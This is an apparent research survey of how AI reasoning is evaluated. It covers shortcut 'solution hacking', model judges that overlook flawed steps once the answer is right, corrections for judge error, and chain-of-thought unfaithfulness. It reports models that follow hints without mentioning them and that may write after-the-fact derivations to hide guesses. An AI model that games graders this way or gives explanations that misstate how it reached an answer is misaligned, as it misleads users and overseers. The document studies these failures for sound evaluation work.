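Suppose half of a model's solutions have sound reasoning, and 90% of these get the right answer, compared with 10% of the others. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.9 for solutions with sound reasoning, 0.1 for the others, and 0.5 overall. Training therefore favours sound reasoning overall, even though it also rewards some right answers reached by unsound reasoning.

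The effect stops once every answer to a problem is right, because all the solutions then earn the same reward and none is above average. When the researchers repeated the training, nearly all the answers to the fully learned problems were right after 400 steps. But on the median problem, the judge approved the reasoning behind only about 70% of the right answers.

### Reasoning in a model's most confident solutions

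A high CoT-Pass@k at large k may depend on one good solution among hundreds, while a user usually sees only one solution. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, therefore mark only the solutions in which a model is most confident:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem.
2. For each solution, the researchers take the 10% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, and average those probabilities. A higher average means more confidence.
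3. They rank all of the model's solutions to a test by this average and keep the top 10%.
4. GPT-4o-mini scores a sample of these from 1 to 5 for internal consistency, logical flow, useful steps and factual accuracy. The average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, is the Filtered Reasoning Score.

On MATH-500, two models with 7 billion parameters tied at 63.6% answer accuracy, but one had a Filtered Reasoning Score of 94.0 and the other 77.5. Checking only the answers would miss this kind of difference, even among the most confident solutions. Across six tests, Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident solutions had the right answer 79.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but Phi-4-Reasoning scored 69.7 for reasoning and the DeepSeek model scored 88.5.

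The Filtered Reasoning Score averages the quality of the reasoning over both right and wrong answers, so it is not a joint score. It also lowers the mark for steps that contribute nothing, so a sound argument followed by rambling can score worse than a neat one. The study covers nine models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the results may differ for larger models.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

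A solution can contain no mistakes and still avoid the work that a question was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, call this "solution hacking". By their definition, the answer is right, but at an essential step the model searches, guesses or recalls something instead of deriving it. They use three tests to decide whether a solution qualifies:

1. The shortcut replaces an essential step that the question is meant to test. Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
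2. The shortcut avoids the skill in question. An unusual method that uses the skill is acceptable.
3. The reasoning doesn't establish the answer independently. For example, it shows only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

In one case, a model had to find a formula for a sequence that began 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. It guessed that the nth term was n times some number near 1.6, rounded down, and picked the golden ratio, about 1.618. The formula was correct and matched the terms the model checked. But multiplying by 1.61 instead gives the same first twelve terms and a different thirteenth, so the check couldn't show that the formula was correct.

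Derivation-adjusted accuracy is the share of solutions that have a right answer and no such shortcut. It is a form of joint accuracy that counts shortcuts, but not ordinary mistakes, as wrong reasons. When Ren and colleagues ran a conventional step checker on solutions with right answers, it reported errors in 53% of those without a shortcut and found no errors in 15% of those with one.

Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. The researchers flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to contest problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition of a shortcut requires a right one. Among only the newest and strongest models, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

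The wrong-reason share is the share of right answers whose worked solutions fail this criterion. It ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models on the contest problems and Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the percentages for five of these models.

| | Answer accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Flagged share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 11.0 |
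| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 40.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 44.1 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest answer accuracy but came third after the adjustment. The differences between the top three are small, though, and the panel of AI judges misses some shortcuts and flags some sound work. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the three judges. Because no model judged its own work, both other judges had to agree to flag a Gemini solution, whereas two votes out of three were enough for GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3. Gemini's 8.2% may therefore be too low by comparison.

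Newer models generally used fewer shortcuts. The flagged share of all solutions fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

### When search is a legitimate method

Whether a search counts as a shortcut depends on its role in the solution. Ren and colleagues accept trying possible roots of an equation if this is a normal method for the problem and the solver covers all the possibilities. They also accept checking every case, eliminating options in a multiple-choice question, and numerically checking a result the solver has already derived. They reject a search that stops at the first candidate that fits, unless the solver shows that no other candidate could fit.

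Two solutions to chemistry questions show the difference. In both, the model had to identify a metal salt from measurements. In one, it used the measurements to derive an equation linking the masses of the salt's two parts, tried iron, and used the same equation to rule out other metals. In the other, it remembered thallium sulfate and confirmed that this compound is 81% metal by mass, as the question required. It could have ruled out thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%) by calculating their percentages, but it didn't.

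Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example is harder to accept. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root of the number, which is about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 to see which were prime. It then multiplied groups of six until one gave the right product. The researchers classify this as a shortcut because the search replaced the intended number theory and confirmed only that the candidate matched the product.

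But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so checking that the six numbers are prime and that their product matches proves the result. Taking the sixth root to narrow the search is also sensible mathematics. The solution seems to pass the third test, and the objection to it depends on what the question's author wanted to see. An author who wants to exclude this method should probably state that in the question.

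A grader could still reasonably reject the solution in a number theory test, just as a teacher might reject a calculator answer in a long division test. A user who only wants the primes has no reason to object to the solution. Derivation-adjusted accuracy therefore measures whether a model showed a particular skill, which is a narrower question than whether its reasons support its answer.

For the same reason, the measure suits only questions that call for a derivation. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their detector on general-knowledge questions, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions, because people normally answer such questions by recalling a fact. They advise against using the measure on these questions, and recommend reporting results separately for each subject on mixed tests such as Humanity's Last Exam.

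The format of the answer seems to matter too. The flagged share was 42% on the mathematics problems in Humanity's Last Exam but 16% on PHYBench, a set of difficult physics problems. The answers in PHYBench are formulas, which are harder to find by trial and error than whole numbers. The two tests also differ in subject, so the format may not explain the whole difference, but asking for a formula is an easy way to discourage guessing.

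### Telling models not to use shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested whether models could derive the answers if they had to. They gave three models hard problems with an ordinary prompt and with four prompts that discouraged shortcuts. All four let a model say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. The strictest, "pre-commit", told the model to state its planned derivation first and to label each key step as derived or guessed. A milder one, "guardrail", explained the marking rule and allowed searching where it was the intended method.

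| Prompt | Answer accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Flagged share of all solutions | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Guardrail | 39.8 | 35.1 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Pre-commit | 33.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 | 22.5 |

With the strictest prompt, answer accuracy fell by 8.2 points, but derivation-adjusted accuracy fell by only 3.4. The models mostly abstained on problems where they would otherwise have taken a shortcut. Ren and colleagues argue that if the models had been able to derive those answers, derivation-adjusted accuracy would have risen once shortcuts were ruled out. Since it didn't, much of the original score probably came from problems the models couldn't properly solve.

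This is a reasonable reading, but the strict prompt also removed correct answers that had acceptable derivations. These made up 3.4 of the 8.2 points lost, and the other 4.8 were answers that the judges would have flagged. In physics, few correct answers had relied on shortcuts, so most of the lost answers had been properly derived. Accuracy there fell from 28.1% to 21.2%, and derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. The guardrail prompt did better overall because it removed some shortcut answers without lowering derivation-adjusted accuracy.

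On easier problems, the models could sometimes replace a shortcut with a derivation. One prompt, which asked for proof that the answer was necessary or unique, raised derivation-adjusted accuracy on contest mathematics from 51.9% to 56.2%.

Some of the fall in flagged solutions may also come from better presentation. A model that has guessed a formula can write a plausible derivation afterwards, and the judges see only the written solution. Ren and colleagues included the option to abstain partly because they worried that a ban alone would encourage models to hide their shortcuts.

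### Partial credit in ReasoningMath-Plus

All the joint measures above give no credit for a right answer if the working is rejected. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* introduced ReasoningMath-Plus, a set of 150 problems that uses a weighted sum instead. Each problem comes with a list of two to ten claims that a solution needs, and an AI judge uses the list to decide whether each step is valid.

The score for the working starts at 10 times the share of valid steps. It then loses up to 3 points if the number of steps differs from the reference solution, and up to 5 for an error, with the largest deduction for an error in the first step. The overall score is 70% of the working score plus 3 points for a right answer. The table applies these rules to invented solutions to a problem whose reference solution has five steps.

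| Solution | Score for working | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, five valid steps | 10 | 10 |
| Right answer, ten valid steps | 7 | 7.9 |
| Right answer, five steps, only the first invalid | 3 | 5.1 |

A flawless solution loses 3 points if it is twice as long as the reference, and about a point for even one extra step. This makes the low published scores hard to interpret. The best of 14 models scored only 4.89 out of 10 for working, and the two deductions lowered models' scores by roughly 3 points on average. Some of that loss was for length, which has little to do with whether the reasoning was sound.

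The benchmark's makers found that 66 of 996 right answers (6.6%) scored 3 or less for working, and they call these lucky guesses. The third solution in the table would also fall into this group, even if the model noticed its first mistake and then gave a complete argument. But a solution with one unjustified step at the end would score above 3, even if the answer depended entirely on that step. Derivation-adjusted accuracy would give that solution no credit if the model guessed the step that the question was meant to test.

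## Whether model judges notice bad reasoning behind a right answer

CoT-Pass@k and derivation-adjusted accuracy both rely on model judges to assess the reasoning. If the judges base their assessments mainly on the answer, these measures provide little information beyond answer accuracy. Researchers test judges by inserting known errors into correct solutions (error injection) and counting how many the judges detect.

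### VAIR: flawed solutions with correct answers

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built VAIR ("Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning"), a set of 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Each solution ends in the correct answer but has one of four flaws, with about 250 solutions for each flaw.

For example, in a class of 24, half the students are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are doing homework. A sound way to find the number doing homework is to calculate 24/2 = 12, 24/3 = 8, 12 + 8 = 20 and 24 − 20 = 4.

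- **Missing premises:** the question asks only how many students are doing homework, but the solution still uses the 24, the half and the third.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** the solution starts with 24 − 20 = 4 and only later explains where the 20 came from.
- **Missing reasoning:** the solution leaves out a necessary step, such as 12 + 8 = 20.
- **Circular reasoning:** the solution argues in grand language that the answer must be 4 because only 4 completes the class.

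The researchers asked nine models to grade each solution from 0 to 3 and counted a flaw as detected if the grade was below 3. They also had 195 people solve and grade problems, using the same instructions.

| | Flawed solutions detected (%) |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 |
| People | 74.5 |

Every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, so a lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain the misses. People solved 80.8%, only about six points more than their detection rate. Sun and colleagues conclude that models, unlike people, are much worse at evaluating reasoning than at producing it.

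People compare less well with the models than the table suggests. They gave less than full marks to 16.9% of the sound solutions, while the models did so for 3.4% to 9.5%. After subtracting these false flags from the detection rates, the margin is about 58 points for people, at least 74 for Claude Fable 5 and between 42 and 48 for GPT-5. People also graded only the easier school problems, and the models did worse on the harder ones. The best models are therefore probably better than the average participant at this task, although their grading falls further short of their own problem-solving ability than people's does.

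### Whether a deleted step is always a flaw

Models detected most of the circular arguments but did poorly on solutions with a deleted step. People also did poorly on these, flagging about half of them, which Sun and colleagues describe as close to chance. But people flagged only 17% of sound solutions, so they did notice many of the gaps, or at least found those solutions less convincing.

In one problem, the solver has to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip. The first stop is after 20 miles, and the second is 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution says 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the correct answer, 25, without showing the step that subtracts 15. DeepSeek R1 noticed the omission but called it minor, assuming the student had done the subtraction mentally.

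Sun and colleagues classify this as inventing an excuse for the flaw. A teacher might well agree with DeepSeek, because the missing step is a single subtraction and the question gives the number to subtract. The grading instructions mention "logical leaps", but none of their worked examples shows a deleted step. Some misses by both people and models may therefore reflect a more lenient standard about which steps a solution must include.

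Language-model judges can accept a step that omits a necessary rule. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solver had to show that an object was "controlled". The solver cited the facts that the object was operational and a dispenser, but omitted the rule connecting these facts to the conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, while the language-model judges accepted it. The facts don't imply the conclusion without the rule, so a judge that supplies the rule is completing the argument for the solver.

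This also happens outside mathematics. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on definitions with a part removed or changed. In 78 cases, two reasoning models both accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without extended reasoning rejected. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 restated the missing condition in its reasoning and then marked the incomplete definition as correct.

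Mancoridis and Hitzig had each of ten models judge its own reasons. Each model wrote a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete reason, then had to say whether the answer was right and the reason incomplete. On average, the models said so about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When the reason was deliberately wrong instead of incomplete, the figure was about 79%. GPT-4o recognised all of its own wrong reasons, while GPT-5 did about as well as chance, though on a small number of items.

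These results combine two possible failures, since a model may miss a fault or may not have written a faulty reason in the first place. The example in the instructions shows how easily the second can happen. The question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the example of an incomplete reason is "11 is the only one that isn't divisible by 2 or 3". But this reason rules out the other three options and also proves that 11 is prime, because every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. A judge that correctly called it complete would be marked wrong.

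Agreement between a model's two roles is also a poor substitute for accuracy. Across the ten models, those with higher agreement also repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Within a single model, however, higher agreement on a topic didn't predict more mistakes on it.

A test-maker who penalises omissions therefore has to say which ones count. One workable rule would be to accept an omission if a reader could fill it in from the question and the steps already written, without having to find the main idea of the solution. Under this rule, the bicycle solution would pass and the *LogicGraph* solution would fail.

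### Evidence that the answer influences the verdict

Model judges withheld full marks from at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, including those that a model had written to look like genuine attempts. This suggests that the judges solve the problem themselves and check whether the answers match, which Sun and colleagues call answer confirmation bias. The comparison with VAIR isn't conclusive, because these solutions contained ordinary mistakes, such as wrong formulas, rather than VAIR's four flaws.

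Claude Haiku 5.5 classified how each judge had approached the solution, based on the judge's written reasoning. Haiku's labels suggest that on many VAIR items the judge solved the problem first and then overlooked or excused the flaw. In one case, GPT-5.4 recalculated every number in a shuffled solution, described the order as "not ideal", and gave full marks. The classifications are rough, since its labels matched human labels on only about three quarters of a sample of 100.

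Another example is less clear. A collector has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and a circular solution uses the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. According to the paper, the model credited the student with an equation that wasn't there. But the solution does contain the equation in words (20 is the one number that makes 60 when added to its double), although it never shows how to solve it.

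Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the reasoning the model has just read is valid. On GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on solutions the model had judged correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions the model had accepted. They conclude that a correct answer corrupts the model's internal representation of the reasoning.

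However, the model's verdict matched the truth in all of the probe's training examples. The probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead of the truth, and it would then fail whenever the verdict was wrong. A second probe, trained on all the groups, still did little better than chance on flaws the model had accepted. This is better evidence that the model had no easily readable record of those flaws.

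The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with causal patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity during a run:

1. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged.
2. They ran the model on the altered solutions and saved its activations at the position of the answer.
3. They ran it again on the original solutions, but replaced the activations at that position with the saved ones.
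4. They counted how often the verdict changed from valid to invalid.

| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The reasoning was the same in every run, so the answer must have caused these changes. The experiment shows that the verdict depends heavily on the answer. It is weaker evidence that a correct answer stops a model from noticing other flaws, because even a careful judge would reject a solution whose final number is wrong, and the model may have rejected the patched solutions for that reason alone. Patching also requires access to a model's weights, so the researchers couldn't try it on the leading commercial models.

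Three process reward models, which are trained to score reasoning step by step, had similar difficulties. They detected between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions in VAIR, and the best of them caught 49% of the deleted steps. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be partly responsible. Developers often label a step automatically by having a strong model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap in the reasoning and still reach that answer, so the step before or after the gap gets a good label.

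### Replacing one step

A step that contradicts the one before it is clearly wrong, while it is less certain whether deleted or shuffled steps should count as flaws. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each so that it no longer followed, for example by reversing a comparison or swapping two quantities. They then tested three judges in two ways.

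| Judge | Wrong step noticed, given the step | Sound step rejected | Error reported, given the whole solution | Sound solution rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

Judges were good at noticing bad reasoning when asked whether a given step followed from the earlier ones. When they had to search a whole solution, they reported an error in about 90% of flawed solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of sound ones. They identified the faulty step in only 56% to 68% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 noticed the most wrong steps but also rejected nearly three in ten sound ones, so detection rates should be reported with false-flag rates.

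Mittal and Arike also deleted up to 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. Average ratings stayed around 3 even with the most deletions. The reference ratings came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps but was also one of the three judges, so the size of the judges' error is uncertain. The general result, that judges notice contradictions more readily than omissions, agrees with VAIR.

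Other tests use mistakes that models made themselves. ProcessBench, from December 2024, tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step in solutions by twelve language models. Existing process reward models were weak at identifying the faulty step, both on ProcessBench and on a similar test, PRMBench. These tests measure a judge on its own, and its errors could matter more or less once its verdicts go into a published score.

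### The audit of CoT-Pass@k

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, followed the errors into the score itself. In September 2026 they reported an audit that used the measure's original instructions and its rule of judging every solution three times. They selected 720 correctly answered solutions by two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to competition and school problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program then made four altered copies of each:

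- **Intermediate number:** one number in the middle of the reasoning changes slightly, and the final answer stays correct.
- **Truncation:** the last quarter of the reasoning disappears, and the correct answer follows the gap.
- **Final answer:** only the final answer changes.
- **Consistent final answer:** the correct answer changes to the same wrong number everywhere it appears, so the reasoning seems to support it.

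The table shows the percentage of solutions that the judges approved by majority. R1-distill is the judge that Wen and colleagues used when they introduced CoT-Pass@k.

| | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| Intermediate number | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Truncation | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Final answer | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Consistent final answer | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge's approval. A wrong number at the end cut approval by 75 points for V4-Flash, 64 for Qwen3.6 and 20 for R1-distill. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, carrying the wrong answer through the reasoning raised approval again, even though it added more errors. Checking the mathematics would give a judge no reason to favor these solutions. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges respond mostly to whether the reasoning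 and the answer agree.

The result for intermediate numbers is less damaging than it looks. Most of the solutions were well over 10,000 tokens long, and the researchers didn't check whether later steps used the altered number. A single wrong digit could be in a side calculation or an abandoned attempt. Human experts might approve many of these solutions too, since most of the errors that Yeadon and colleagues found behind right answers didn't affect the conclusion. Still, the task was to decide whether each solution was "logically sound and free of errors in reasoning", and a judge that followed this instruction strictly would have rejected at least some.

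R1-distill's results are harder to explain. It approved 71% of solutions with a wrong final answer, and approved fewer when the wrong answer ran through the reasoning. Its verdicts also conflicted on 22% of the unaltered solutions for which it gave three verdicts. Its small size, 8 billion parameters, may be part of the reason. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that evaluating a reasoning chain usually takes more ability than judging its final answer, because the judge has to verify many steps.

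Approving wrong answers doesn't raise CoT-Pass@k directly, but it is a bad sign for a judge whose job is to find subtler errors.

### A smaller gap on newer models

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the judge changes the score. With 64 attempts per problem and Qwen3.6 as the judge, the average gap between Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

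Two changes contributed. The judge approved 94.8% of the newer models' right answers, up from 61.6% for the older ones. The newer models also gave the right answer many times on the problems they could solve, and a problem earns credit if the judge approves even one of the 64 attempts. If a model solves a problem only once and the judge rejects 38% of right answers, the problem has a 38% chance of losing its credit. With 30 right answers and a 5% rejection rate, that chance is practically zero if the rejections are independent.

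A small gap doesn't prove that the judge is failing, because even a perfect judge would report one if the newer models nearly always reasoned soundly when they answered correctly. But the judge's results on the injected errors make the small gap hard to interpret, since this judge would probably report one even if some of the reasoning were bad.

Part of the remaining gap arose because some judges reached their token limit before giving a verdict, and a judgment without a verdict can't count as an approval. This happened in 33% to 54% of Gemma 4's judgments of the Qwen3.5 models' longer solutions. Gemma 4's judgments gave an average gap of 5.7 points, compared with a gap of only 1.4 points from Qwen3.6's judgments of the same solutions. Counting Gemma 4's unfinished judgments as approvals removed 93% of its gap.

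The audit has limits. The newer models that solved the problems had at most 9 billion parameters, and no company's flagship model served as a judge. Claude Fable 5 did much better than GPT-5 on VAIR, so a stronger judge might also notice more of these errors. The altered solutions all came from one model family, and other models may write errors that are easier or harder to notice.

The results weaken the argument by Wen and colleagues that training on right answers extends what a model can reason through. They relied on R1-distill's approval, which is now weak evidence that the steps are sound. Their conclusion may still be right. They studied a Qwen2.5 model, and the judges reject many of that model's right answers. The audit doesn't show how many of those rejections were justified.

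### Judging students' work

Most of these tests use solutions written by models, and judges may be less reliable on human writing. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with expert markers on 224 exam solutions by secondary-school students and 224 language-model solutions to the same 14 problems.

The judges' marks matched the expert's exactly on 26% to 38% of the students' solutions and 37% to 68% of the models' solutions. On the students' work, even the best judge was off by two points or more 26% of the time. A second human marker matched the first on 82% of a sample of 50 and was never off by two points, so the marking scheme wasn't the main problem.

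Mao and colleagues examined the 64 solutions that Gemini 3 Pro misgraded by at least two points. In about 41%, it misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 31%, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Telling it to verify the solution before grading raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%.

These are errors in total marks, and the study doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. But they suggest that a judge's error rates apply only to the kind of writing it was tested on. A school that wants to use a judge would need to test it on its own pupils' work.

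### Correcting for a judge's errors

If the error rates are known, a simple formula can correct for them. Suppose that a fraction p of right answers have a wrong reason. The judge flags a fraction d of these (its detection rate) and a fraction f of the sound ones (its false-flag rate). The total share it flags is:

q = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

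Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction matters even when the flagged rate looks reasonable. If 10% of solutions have wrong reasoning, a judge that detects half of them and mistakenly flags 5% of the rest will flag 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of all solutions. That is close to the true rate, but almost half of the flagged solutions have sound reasoning.

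Ren and colleagues published enough data to apply the formula to the shortcut detector used for derivation-adjusted accuracy. PhD-level experts labelled 300 solutions, and the detector's figures cover 293 of them. The detector flagged 63 of the 103 solutions in which experts had found a shortcut, a detection rate of 61.2%, and 32 of the 190 they considered clean, a false-flag rate of 16.8%. In total, it flagged 95 of the 293 solutions, or 32.4%. The corrected rate is therefore (32.4 − 16.8) / (61.2 − 16.8), which gives 35.2% when calculated from the unrounded rates.

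This necessarily equals the experts' own figure, because all three inputs come from the same labelled solutions. The match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the correction works on other solutions.

Ren and colleagues argue that all their published shortcut rates are lower bounds because the detector's misses outnumber its false flags. That was true of the labelled sample, but it depends on how common shortcuts are. If p is the true shortcut rate, d the share of shortcuts detected, and f the false-positive rate, misses outnumber false flags only when p × (1 − d) > (1 − p) × f, or p > f / (1 − d + f). With a miss rate of 38.8% and a false-positive rate of 16.8%, the true shortcut rate must exceed 16.8 / (38.8 + 16.8), or about 30%.

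| True shortcut rate | Rate the detector would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 21.3% |
| 20% | 25.7% |
| 30% | 30.1% |
| 40% | 34.6% |
| 50% | 39.0% |

The detector would report too many shortcuts if the true rate were below about 30%. It would also shrink a 50-point difference in the true rate to 22 points in the reported rate.

### Why the detector's error rates may not transfer

The table's false-flag rate of 16.8% can't apply to every group of solutions in the study. At that rate, the detector should flag at least 16.8% of solutions even where there are no shortcuts, but it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems. Its false-flag rate on those problems must have been far lower.

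Applying the correction to other published rates also gives some impossible results. Kimi-K3's flagged rate of 12.3% becomes −10%. GPT-4.1's rate of 60.4% becomes 98%, which is possible but hard to believe. The overall rate on the harder problems, 33.2%, becomes a plausible 37%. The error rates evidently differ between models and difficulty levels, so a single correction can't be right for all.

The way the researchers chose the labelled sample may explain part of this. They used an earlier version of the detector to select 107 flagged and 193 unflagged solutions, which gave them more flagged solutions than a random sample would have had. Experts then found no shortcut in about 40 of the 107. A later version of the same detector is likely to flag such solutions again because they look suspicious, so having too many of them in the sample makes the false-flag rate look too high. The detection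 rate is probably too high as well, because the sample also has too many of the shortcuts that the earlier version could already recognise.

Ren and colleagues allow for this in an appendix with a different correction. They calculate the fraction of flagged solutions in which experts confirmed a shortcut and the fraction of unflagged solutions in which experts found one. These fractions don't depend on how many solutions of each kind the researchers selected. In physics they were 53.6% and 16.7%. If the earlier detector flags 13% of physics solutions, the estimated shortcut rate is 0.536 × 0.13 + 0.167 × 0.87, or about 22%. The estimates rose in all three subjects, which supports the claim that the earlier detector undercounted shortcuts by the three strongest models it covered.

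This correction also depends on the mix of solutions. Applying the overall fractions, 62.6% and 20.7%, to the easy problems would imply that about 22% of the solutions contain shortcuts, almost all of them unflagged. That is unlikely for textbook exercises that models get right 89% of the time, so neither correction should be used on kinds of problems that the experts didn't label.

The detector found 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics, but only 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Ren and colleagues attribute many of the misses to judges that didn't redo the work reported in a solution. In one case, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. Giving judges a calculator and a search tool would probably help with such cases.

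### Checks for a judged metric

Reports of a metric that relies on a model judge should include how that judge responds to injected errors. Taşaltı and colleagues propose testing the judge on solutions with corrupted reasoning but correct final answers. If approval doesn't fall, the metric can't be used to distinguish sound reasoning from corrupted reasoning. They estimate that their tests used about a sixth as many judge tokens as marking the solutions for their main comparison, and a developer needs to run the tests only once for each judge.

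The injected errors should include several kinds, with separate results for each, because a judge that catches contradictions may miss omissions. Someone should also check that each error affects the argument. It also helps to include solutions that carry a wrong answer consistently through the reasoning, since they show whether the judge checks the mathematics or only internal consistency.

Taşaltı and colleagues also recommend publishing the metric beside the version without a judge, such as Pass@k for CoT-Pass@k, at more than one token limit. The same table should include the number of judgments that ended without a verdict, so that readers can see how much of the difference came from judges that ran out of tokens.

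False flags need as much attention as misses. To measure them, experts have to label sound solutions from each group being compared, such as each model or level of difficulty. A random sample is simplest. If researchers oversample suspicious cases, they need to weight the results to match the full set. Estimating a false-flag rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 sound solutions, more than twice as many as the shortcut detector's sample contained across all models and subjects.

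## Whether the stated reason is the one the model used

Even a judge that made no mistakes could confirm only that a stated reason is true and supports the answer. The model may have reached the answer another way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Lindsey and colleagues' research on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 partly by using a kind of lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That is a correct way to get 95, so a marker would record an RR, even though the explanation leaves out part of what the model did.

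### A right answer taken from a hint

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and the prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is C, 30 cm. The model picks C because the professor favors it. It then writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. The calculation is correct and proves the answer, but the model did not use it to choose C.

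A researcher can test this by changing the hint. If the professor now prefers D (32 cm) and the model switches to D, the hint decided the answer. A model that relied on the calculation would still choose 30 cm. Both models get the same marks on the original question.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial models on medical questions with correct and incorrect hints:

| | Accuracy with a correct hint | Followed an incorrect hint | Accuracy lost with an incorrect hint |
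|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 80% | 69 points |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 74% | 65 points |
| Gemini | 99% | 85% | 74 points |

These figures imply that the models were at most about 90% accurate without hints. So when the hint was correct, at least one in ten of their right answers depended on it, and probably many more did. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hints. Claude mentioned them in 51% of cases with an incorrect hint.

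### Testing whether explanations mention a cue

The medical study is an example of a cue-mention test, which usually has four steps:

1. The researchers ask a question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the items on which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. They check, usually with a judge, whether the explanation mentions the cue.

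In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested a subtle cue by putting the correct option in the same position, such as B, in every example question in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

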